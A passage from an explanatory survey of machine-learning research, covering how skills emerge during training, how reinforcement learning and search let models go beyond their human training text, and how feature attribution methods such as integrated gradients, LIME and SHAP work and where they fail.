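The team also trained networks to turn statements into questions. Like the bracket examples in the previous section, the training sentences fitted two rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the first auxiliary verb. In "the unicorn that can sing does dance", the main auxiliary is "does" and the first is "can". On sentences like this, which distinguish the rules, three-layer networks typically scored about 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. Six-layer networks were more consistent, but they didn't always learn the correct rule. Most scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

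The evidence from real language models is weaker. The team reset the last attention layer and the output table of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, rather than training models from scratch. They did this with 80 seeds and continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, one cluster of models scored near 0% and another scored 25% or more. Since guessing among four options gives 25%, the main difference was whether a model had learned to give a valid answer. Models with 1.5 billion weights learned this in every run.

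### Finding the step at which a skill appears

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when a skill appears during training and what changes inside the model at that point. The study used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten training runs per size, each from a different random seed. Each run has 154 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), spaced 1,000 steps apart after the first 1,000 training steps.

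In one task, the model saw a sequence of numbers followed by the same sequence without its last number. It solved the task if it gave the missing number a higher probability than any other token. For each run that had solved the task by the end of training, the researchers used binary search to find the first successful checkpoint. They repeatedly tested the middle checkpoint, then searched the earlier half if it succeeded or the later half if it failed. This takes about eight tests instead of 154. The method works only if models keep the skill once they learn it, and the researchers checked that they did.

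All ten runs with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned to copy the sequence, but some runs of smaller models never did. Models of the same size learned it at different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability the model assigned to the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing marking cannot explain this jump.

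To find the cause, the researchers compared the first successful checkpoint with the one just before it:

1. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded how each attention head distributed its attention.
2. They ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, replaced one head's attention pattern with the recorded one, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
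3. After testing every head in this way, they selected the 16 with the largest effects and replaced all their patterns at once. They left out heads that were merely shifting attention to the first token, a common habit that carries little information.

Replacing these patterns closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints. Two of the heads had changed from nearly uniform attention to clear patterns, one attending to the previous token and the other to the token the model had to copy. The method also worked for completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and identifying which of two people was receiving something. In the last task, one head attended mostly to "John" at one checkpoint but had shifted to the correct name, "Mary", by the next.

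This experiment changes only where the heads attend. The information they copy and all the MLP computations still come from the earlier checkpoint, so those parts must already have been good enough. But the two checkpoints are usually only 1,000 steps apart, so the result doesn't show how long those parts had been good enough.

It is also unclear whether copying is a single skill. Models learned to complete different sequences at different training steps. In the largest models, the 16 most important attention heads for one sequence overlapped with those for another nearly five times as much as expected by chance, but in one run the overlap was only 1.4 times chance.

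### Supplying the right attention pattern

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also built tasks for which they did know it. In one, a one-layer transformer is given 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each output bit is 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits are 1, and the model must learn which three. Finding only two of them doesn't help, because the third is equally likely to keep or reverse the answer. A partly correct pattern therefore does no better than guessing, so the loss gives little indication of how to improve.

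The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped abruptly each time the model learned another output bit. At one of these drops, the attention of two heads narrowed to the relevant input bits. The researchers then trained new models with a bonus added to the attention scores of the relevant bits before the softmax. These models learned smoothly and almost immediately, without plateaus. When each output depended on eight bits instead of three, ordinary training made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but training with the bonus finished in under 1,000.

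The difficulty roughly follows the number of possible patterns. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight, but only one way to choose all 16, and the models learned that case easily.

In a second task, the models predicted rows of coloured cells in which each cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before. Longer rows lengthened the plateau, even though the rule was no more complicated. With 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers supplied the pattern, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every length.

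More attention heads also improved performance on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that training searches for a useful pattern in each head separately. If each head had an independent 5% chance of learning the pattern within a certain time, at least one of eight heads would learn it 34% of the time, and at least one of 32 would learn it 81% of the time. This would help explain why larger models learn skills earlier and more reliably.

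These results are strong evidence that attention patterns are the bottleneck for some simple skills in small models. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether this also holds for more sophisticated abilities or for models with over a billion weights.

Other mechanisms develop gradually even when the behaviour changes suddenly. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that slowly build internal features before they suddenly master the whole task. This differs from grokking because the models see each example only once and do badly even on the training data until the jump. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which many attention heads gradually became more like induction heads, and their combined effect produced a sharp transition.

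### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

Even if a model learns every skill abruptly, its loss can fall smoothly, because each skill affects only a small share of tokens. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a formula. They assume that predicting text depends on many separate skills and facts, which they call quanta, and that a model has either learned a quantum or has not. Models learn the most frequently used ones first. The share of tokens that need the k-th quantum is

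pₖ = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where α determines how quickly the shares decline and ζ(α+1) is a constant that makes them add up to one. Suppose the loss on a token is b before the model learns the relevant quantum and a afterwards. Once it has learned the first n quanta, its average loss is

loss = a + (b − a) × share of tokens that need an unlearned quantum ≈ a + constant × n^(−α)

With α = 1, the first quantum is relevant to 61% of tokens, the second to 15% and the third to 7%. After the model has learned 10 quanta, 5.8% of tokens still need one it hasn't learned, and after 100 quanta, 0.6% do. The hundredth quantum is relevant to only 0.006% of tokens. When the model learns it, the loss on those tokens falls from b to a, but the average loss falls by only about 1% of the amount it could still fall, which would be invisible on a graph of the average loss.

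If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to the size of the model, so the loss follows a smooth power law in size. Michaud and colleagues measured α as 0.083 for six Pythia models, so a model with ten times as many weights has a loss about 17% lower. A seventh, larger model did not fit the curve.

Researchers tested this explanation on a mix of 500 tasks, each of which required finding the three relevant bits out of 100. The most common task appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. Networks learned individual tasks abruptly, but their average loss across tasks fell smoothly. This shows that the explanation can work, but the researchers had designed the data to satisfy its assumptions.

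The results on real text are less clear-cut. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size, but for most it fell over several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting the tokens in this second group depends on several quanta. They admit that it might be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process, and that some sharp drops could be noise because they used only one seed per size.

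They also grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients, assuming that similar gradients indicate the same skill. One group contained tokens that continue a numerical sequence, similar to the numbered lists that Baherwani and colleagues later saw models learn abruptly. Under the theory, the group sizes should have declined with an exponent of −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is compatible with the theory but too imprecise to support it strongly.

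According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model accurately predicts the effect of network size but usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with more training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a distribution of skills similar to the one the model assumes, starting from more basic assumptions, but suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. The loss curve can be smooth whether networks learn individual skills suddenly or gradually, so a smooth curve can't show which occurs.

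### Sorting the cases

Zhilin Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, distinguishes three sources of apparent jumps.

| Source | What happens | How to test for it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The metric | The model improves smoothly, but the score has a threshold | See whether the jump disappears with a continuous measure | Long sums marked all-or-nothing |
| A finite-size transition | A smooth change becomes steeper as the system grows | Compare the curves for systems of several sizes | Networks of linked concepts in simplified theories |
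| A new mechanism | The model begins to compute the answer differently | Remove the mechanism, or insert it into a model without the skill | Attention patterns in Pythia |

Finite-size transitions are familiar from physics and the mathematics of networks. In a very large random network where each node links to fewer than one other on average, every connected group is tiny. With an average of 1.5 links per node, a single group contains 58% of the nodes, and with two links, 80%. In a small network the same change is more gradual. Some theories treat the regularities a model has learned as nodes and propose that an ability appears once enough of them connect. The evidence for these theories comes from simplified models.

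The addition models of Zhao and colleagues are hard to place in the table. Continuous measures rule out the metric as the sole cause of the two clusters, but the researchers did not identify the mechanism that successful models use. The same is true of the MMLU results that depended on pre-training loss. In the Pythia experiments, by contrast, inserting the attention patterns produced the skill, which is direct evidence of a new mechanism.

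A jump can also have more than one cause. A mechanism may form gradually while all-or-nothing scoring makes its effects look sudden. Zhilin Zhao adds that combining easy and hard questions in one score can hide steady progress on the hard ones if results on the easy ones get worse.

### What can developers forecast?

Wei and colleagues report that the relationship between loss and scale has held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so developers can forecast the loss of a large training run well from the results of much smaller ones. But models with the same loss can have different combinations of skills.

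Forecasting when a skill will typically appear is harder. Barez and colleagues describe a method that Snell and colleagues introduced in 2024. Training small models directly on a task makes the ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. Snell and colleagues measured how this shift depended on the amount of task data, then used the relationship to predict when the ability would appear without the extra training. The method worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation. That range is useful but limited, since in Wei and colleagues' list, the GPT-3 model that could add four- and five-digit numbers was trained with 13 times as much computation as the one that could add three-digit numbers.

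Another approach, from Michaud and colleagues, is to estimate how often a skill would help predict the training text. In their model, the less often a skill helps, the later it appears, but the model doesn't account for differences between random seeds.

Forecasts are least reliable for a particular training run. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison of training runs in which abilities usually emerged at similar stages, but some runs differed substantially. By training many small models, researchers can estimate that a skill will appear in, say, 55% of runs, but a developer who can afford only one large run still won't know whether the skill will appear in that run. Baherwani and colleagues' patching experiment cannot be used to warn the developer during the run, because it inserts attention patterns from a checkpoint that already has the skill.

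## How can a model trained on human text do what no human text contains?

A model that fully succeeded at pre-training would continue a chess game or a proof as people do, making the same mistakes equally often. A compressed record of human writing should therefore produce human writing at best, and a less accurate version of it in practice.

This objection allows for modest novelty. The network that learned to add by rotation correctly answered sums it had never seen, and most pairs of 20-digit numbers have never appeared in print, but people already knew how to add them. According to the objection, a model should not be able to outperform everyone who contributed to its data, or solve a problem that nobody had solved.

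Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the objection in *Transcendence*. If several experts answer the same questions equally often, and a model perfectly imitates the mixture of their answers, the model's expected score is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best expert's score. For example, if three experts score 40, 50 and 60, the model's expected score is 50.

### Averaging out individual errors

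The theorem assumes that the model draws its answers from the probabilities it has learned. Developers often adjust those probabilities first, using a setting called temperature. At temperature τ, an option with learned probability p gets a new probability proportional to

p^(1/τ)

A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while a temperature near 0 makes the model pick the most probable option almost every time.

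Suppose weak chess players find the best move in some position 40% of the time and otherwise make one of six blunders, each 10% of the time. A model that imitates them finds the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, 73% of the time at 0.5, and almost always near 0. Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the players, which the best move wins because the errors are scattered. But if 60% of the players made the same blunder, the model would almost always make it at a temperature near 0.

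Zhang and colleagues tested this with transformers of 50 million weights, trained on online chess games between players below a maximum rating. The models saw the moves and results but not the rules or the board. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent is expected to score roughly 95% of the available game points. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. The moves in its training games were less varied, so there may have been fewer scattered errors to cancel.

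Lowering the temperature raised the first model's chance of winning by about two percentage points in an average position, but by more than five in some. This fits the idea of a vote, since weak players may play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not. The vote can only select a move that many players already make.

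### Combining what different people know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* by Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), the same kind of vote worked for facts. A model trained on the writing of 100 simulated experts, each correct on only about 20% of the facts in an invented world, answered over 80% of questions correctly. The study also tested the model on questions that no single expert could answer. For example, a question might ask which river runs through a person's birthplace, when one expert knows the town where the person was born and another knows which river runs through that town.

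The researchers trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights on six million paragraphs of single facts. They also gave it 80,000 examples of two-step questions, each of which a single expert could answer. The model recalled single facts almost perfectly. On questions that combined two experts' knowledge, it scored 34%, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which names and relations often occur together. When it could write down the intermediate answer, it scored over 60%.

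Models can therefore combine knowledge that nobody in their training data had combined, although this model did so unreliably. Writing out the steps helps because each step then needs only one fact, which some expert knew.

A set of 1,000 facts or techniques can be combined into a quadrillion chains of five, over 60 times the number of tokens in Llama 3's training data. Most of those chains are useless, and human text doesn't record which untried ones would work.

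### Attempt, check and reinforce

That information can come from a checker, a program that decides whether an answer is correct. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, now a central part of post-training, uses one in a loop:

1. The model writes several different attempts at a problem.
2. The checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.
3. Training makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable.

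*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) gives the formula that the most common method uses to decide how strongly to reinforce each attempt:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless step in a successful attempt becomes more probable too.

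Pre-training makes the model's output more like text that people wrote. In this loop, the model writes the text itself, and the checker identifies which attempts worked. Learning that an attempt with a one-in-1,000 chance succeeded provides about 10 bits of information. For a school exercise, the checker compares the result with a supplied answer, but nobody has to supply the reasoning. For a formal proof, the checker verifies each step, so it can judge a solution to a problem that nobody had solved before.

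In 2017, Silver and colleagues trained a program to play Go at a superhuman level without using any human games. It learned only from the rules and the results of games against itself.

Language models depend more on what they have already learned. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. With a success rate of one in 1,000, all eight fail more than 99% of the time. Pre-training has to produce a model that sometimes succeeds before reinforcement learning can make it succeed more often.

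### Measuring what a model can do in many attempts

This dependence has led to a dispute over whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only brings out ones the model already had. Much of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers don't know p, so they generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate what share of all possible sets of k attempts includes at least one of them:

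pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If two of ten attempts are correct, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three contain no correct attempt, so pass@3 is 53%.

A model can improve at k = 1 and get worse at large k. Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves the first on 20% of attempts and the second on 2%. Afterwards, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

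| Attempts per problem | Average pass@k before | Average pass@k after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but their starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

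A model can also reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and more attempts allow more lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for some of the hardest problems. On a set from a mathematics competition, the starting model produced at least one valid solution for five of six problems. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems.

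They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models find solutions more efficiently without adding new kinds of reasoning. By contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger one raised pass@k at every k they tested.

### Selecting a method or building one

A controlled experiment supports this conclusion. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a model with 1.5 billion weights to do arithmetic with 11 relabelled numbers. In some problems, the model had to find the result of applying several operations to a starting number. In others, it had to find the starting number from the result. The model could work forwards through the operations, which suits the first type of problem, or backwards, which suits the second.

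The researchers taught some copies of the model one method and other copies both, using problems of two to five steps. They then applied reinforcement learning with problems of six to nine steps. Copies that knew only the forward method levelled off at about 60% accuracy, and those that knew only the backward method at about 50%. Copies that knew both chose between them at random before reinforcement learning, then learned to match the method to the problem and reached at least 95%. The models also got better at carrying out the methods they knew, but no copy that was taught only one method invented the other.

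Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would change their result. Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) reported that it can, because after more than 2,000 training steps on varied tasks, a small model solved some problems that it had failed at every attempt before the training. Another approach is to start with easier problems, so that there are successes to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this can take a model beyond its starting abilities.

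Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues used functions that transform strings of characters. They present their results as evidence that models gain new skills by composing old ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined mathematics problems in pairs, so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Training on these pairs also helped with chains of three problems. A model with 4 billion weights solved 69% of these three-problem chains after this training, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

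Models do worse when their training includes no examples of combined skills. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, with each skill practised separately. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but did not reliably improve on problems that needed both, and their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising combined tasks improves the individual skills, but practising only the individual skills may not be enough for a model to learn to combine them.

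The structure of a combination also affects how readily models learn it. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Models learned balanced expressions, such as (3 + 5) × (7 − 2), before deeply nested ones, such as 3 + (5 × (7 − 2)). They went on to solve problems with more numbers and with expression shapes they had not seen in training, but remained unreliable when the nesting was on the right.

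The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can create new abilities comes from *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, because its researchers knew exactly what the model had seen in pre-training. They trained a transformer on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. It learned to solve new problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers helped at first, but the gains then levelled off.

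The two sides partly disagree about what counts as new. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. It completes the task about once in 1.4 billion attempts, too rarely for anyone to obtain a full solution by sampling. If training raises its accuracy to 99.5% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. Whether training created this ability or brought out an existing one depends on whether we consider the whole task or the individual steps, which the model could already do. The experiments give good evidence that reinforcement learning can make new combinations of steps reliable, but much less evidence that it can produce new elementary steps.

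### Proofs that nobody had written

In autumn 2026, AI systems solved problems that had been open for decades. One was about two functions of a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have similar formulas with many more terms. A shortcut computes the determinant of a 100-by-100 table in under a million operations, but the best known methods for the permanent need about 2¹⁰⁰.

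In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent, a statement known as VP ≠ VNP. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof, and OpenAI released another later that day. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that for an n-by-n table, the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as

2^(c · (log n)^(4/3))

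where c is a positive constant. This eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, because n^k is only 2^(k · log n).

An internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof and wrote the 70-page paper, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. It also wrote about 73,000 lines of code that let the proof-checking program Lean verify the result. The model could not have memorised a published proof, because none existed.

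Many of the ideas in Anthropic's proof were old, however. The proof splits the problem into two cases, using a variant of a theory by the mathematician Volker Strassen. One case ends in diagonalisation, which constructs something that differs from every item on a list. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls diagonalisation "the oldest trick in the book". The proof fits the idea that models recombine human techniques, but most proofs by people would fit that description too.

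A result from the following day is harder to explain as a vote over human writing. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ operations. OpenAI proved that the exponent for the best possible method is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often expressed extreme confidence that the exponent was 2. If the training text reflected that confidence, a vote over it would have favoured the wrong answer.

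These results refute the claim that a model can only return what people have written. They don't show whether the ability came mainly from pre-training, reinforcement learning or search while the model worked on the problem. Search can be extensive. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents, at a cost of millions of dollars, for its September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If 10,000 independent attempts each had a one-in-10,000 chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. This is only an illustration, since real agents may share their progress, but it shows that a model can solve a problem even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed.

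A more direct test would give the same problem to a model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same checker and number of attempts. Even if the earlier model failed in all of 10,000 attempts, we could conclude only that its chance of success was probably below about 0.03% per attempt, which would not prove that it lacked the ability.

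## What do methods that score the parts of an input explain?

When a bank's model rejects a loan application, the applicant may want to know which parts of the application counted against them. Feature attribution methods address this question by giving a score to each part of the input, such as an entry on a form, a word or a pixel. In this literature, a "feature" is a part of the input, not something the network represents internally. Engineers can apply these methods to a trained network without knowing what any of its neurons do.

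### Four ways to compute a score

During training, the gradient shows how the loss changes with each weight. The same calculation with the weights held fixed shows how an output f changes with each part of the input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to draw saliency maps, in which the brightest pixels have the largest gradients:

score of input i = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

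The gradients of a linear model such as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ are its weights, but for a deep network they describe a linear approximation that holds only for very small changes to the input.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example where this fails. An output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output isn't 0. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input x′, such as a black image:

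score of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average gradient along the path. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The scores always add up to the difference between the output for x and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. But if the baseline is a black image, every black pixel scores zero, including those that make up a black cat.

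LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs only the model's outputs. To explain how a model classified a text, it deletes random words many times, records the output each time, and fits a simple weighted sum g to the results. It looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + complexity of g

where z runs over the altered texts and π(z) gives more weight to those that are closer to the original. The coefficients of g are the scores. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no set of scores for patches can express that.

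Shapley values come from a 1953 method for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted them to models under the name SHAP. The idea is to add the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much the output changes when input i arrives:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

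Here n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. Most models can't run with inputs missing, so Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output given the inputs in S. Programs often estimate this by filling the gaps with values from other examples, which treats the inputs as independent. The model may then be given an input that describes a person 1.9 metres tall who weighs 10 kilograms. Programs also usually estimate the scores from a sample of sets, because exact scores can be very hard to compute. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz proved in *Additive Models Explained* (2025) that this is true even for simple additive classifiers.

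| Method | What it compares | What the user or designer fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | The input and a minutely different one | All the other inputs |
| Integrated gradients | The input and a baseline | The baseline and the path |
| LIME | The input and altered copies | The parts, how to remove them, and how near a copy must be |
| Shapley values | Outputs with and without each part | What "absent" means |

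Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no method avoids such choices, and that a study should report its choices along with its scores.

### Two switches

Suppose two switches control a lamp and both are on. The baseline is both off.

| Switches on | Lamp with AND | Lamp with OR |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 |
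| Both | 1 | 1 |

For the AND lamp, the first switch turned on adds 0 and the second adds 1. Each switch comes first in one of the two orders, so its Shapley value is (0 + 1)/2, or one half. For the OR lamp, the first switch adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each switch again gets one half. The scores are identical, even though turning off one switch puts out the AND lamp but not the OR lamp.

This result depends on treating an absent switch as off. If an absent switch is instead treated as equally likely to be on or off, each switch scores 3/8 with AND and 1/8 with OR. The scores then distinguish these two functions, but two scores cannot identify a function in general.

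For exclusive-or with both inputs on and a baseline of both off, switching on the first input raises the output to 1, and switching on the second lowers it back to 0. Averaged over the two orders, each input scores (1 − 1)/2 = 0, the same as if the function ignored it, although changing either input would change the output.

Products of inputs cause a similar problem. *Shapley Sets* (2023) considers the function x₁ + 2x₂x₃ when all three inputs are 1 and their averages are 0. Each input scores 1, but a small change to x₂ or x₃ moves the output twice as far as the same change to x₁.

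### Different methods, different answers

The nine-weight exclusive-or network is small enough to work out all four methods by hand. With both inputs on, each input gets the following score (keeping the gradient's sign):

| Method | Score of each input |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, from both off | 0 |
| Shapley value, from both off | 0 |
| LIME, with almost no weight on the both-off case | about −1 |
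| LIME, with equal weight on all four cases | 0 |

All of these are correct. The −1 means that raising either input slightly would lower the output. The output is the same whether both inputs are on or both are off, so there is no difference to divide between them.

Disagreements like this are common. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a rejected loan for which one method scored a past bankruptcy as a reason for the rejection and another scored it as a reason against. In 86% of the responses to a survey of 24 data scientists, the respondent either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

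Mathematical proofs haven't settled which method to prefer. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet three reasonable conditions, including a form of completeness. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) proved the same kind of result for integrated gradients under other conditions, after researchers had found counterexamples to the original claims. The two methods can disagree. For example, if the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the first rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input and Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

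Even a single method can give different scores for the equally good models in a Rashomon set, for instance when two inputs are strongly correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a Lean-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can be complete, faithful to each model and stable across models.

### Scrambling the network

Even a convincing saliency map, such as one that highlights the bird in a photograph, may reflect the photograph more than the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, which should change any map that depends on what the network learned.

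Plain gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines and needs no training.

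The signs of the integrated gradients scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but people could still make out the bird. The formula multiplies the gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the shape of the image stays visible whatever the gradients are.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks got over 95% of the training examples right. These networks had memorised the labels and could only guess on new images. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

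*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's outcome depends on the images. It used pictures built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object in these pictures, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. When a network is trained on photographs of single objects, a method has fewer chances to go visibly wrong, because the object is usually the relevant part. Failing the original test is therefore good evidence that a map was uninformative in that setting, but not that the method never works.

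### When scores are no better than guessing

People often read a positive score as a sign that raising the input would raise the output, and a zero score as a sign that the input doesn't matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that neither inference is safe. Their theorem has four conditions:

1. The method is complete, and also linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both requirements.
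2. The baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about.
3. The model could be any member of a class rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks form such a class.
4. The user's rule for reading the scores has to work for every model in the class.

Suppose the user wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls as an input increases. Under these conditions, the rule's worst-case chances of being right about models whose output rises and about models whose output falls add up to at most 1, a total that tossing a coin also achieves.

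An example with one input shows why. If the input is 5 and the baseline is 0, completeness requires the score to equal f(5) − f(0). Suppose one model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 5, while another's rises from 0 to 2 at an input of 4, then falls to 1 at 5. Both get a score of 1, but raising the input further would raise the first output and lower the second. The score depends on how the model behaves far from the input being explained, and a flexible model can behave very differently there.

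Critics would most likely question the fourth condition, because models that make a rule fail might be rare in practice. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time for one simple family of curves with a random coefficient. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, and changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment, both at predicting the direction of the change and at identifying the inputs that mattered most. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on the images.

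As a remedy, they suggest changing the input and running the model again. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of cases in which a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too steeply.

### Attention weights as scores

A transformer's attention weights look like ready-made scores for the parts of its input. In the "fish" example, the head gave 61% of its attention to "Thanks" and 22% to "all". Barez and colleagues trace the dispute over whether these weights explain a prediction to two papers from 2019. Jain and Wallace argued that the weights often don't, because in text classifiers they agreed poorly with gradient scores, and very different weights could produce nearly the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that those alternative weights had been chosen separately for each text, whereas a trained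 model must use one procedure to compute the weights for all texts. They also argued that the answer depends on what an explanation is supposed to provide.

Attention weights don't measure what information is moved or how it affects the output. Suppose "Thanks" has an attention weight of 0.61 and "all" has a weight of 0.22. If the value from "Thanks" would raise the score for "fish" by 0.1 and the value from "all" would raise it by 2, their contributions are 0.61 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.22 × 2 = 0.44. "All" contributes about seven times as much despite receiving less attention. In later layers, each position also holds information from earlier tokens, so attention to "all" may pick up information copied there from "Thanks".

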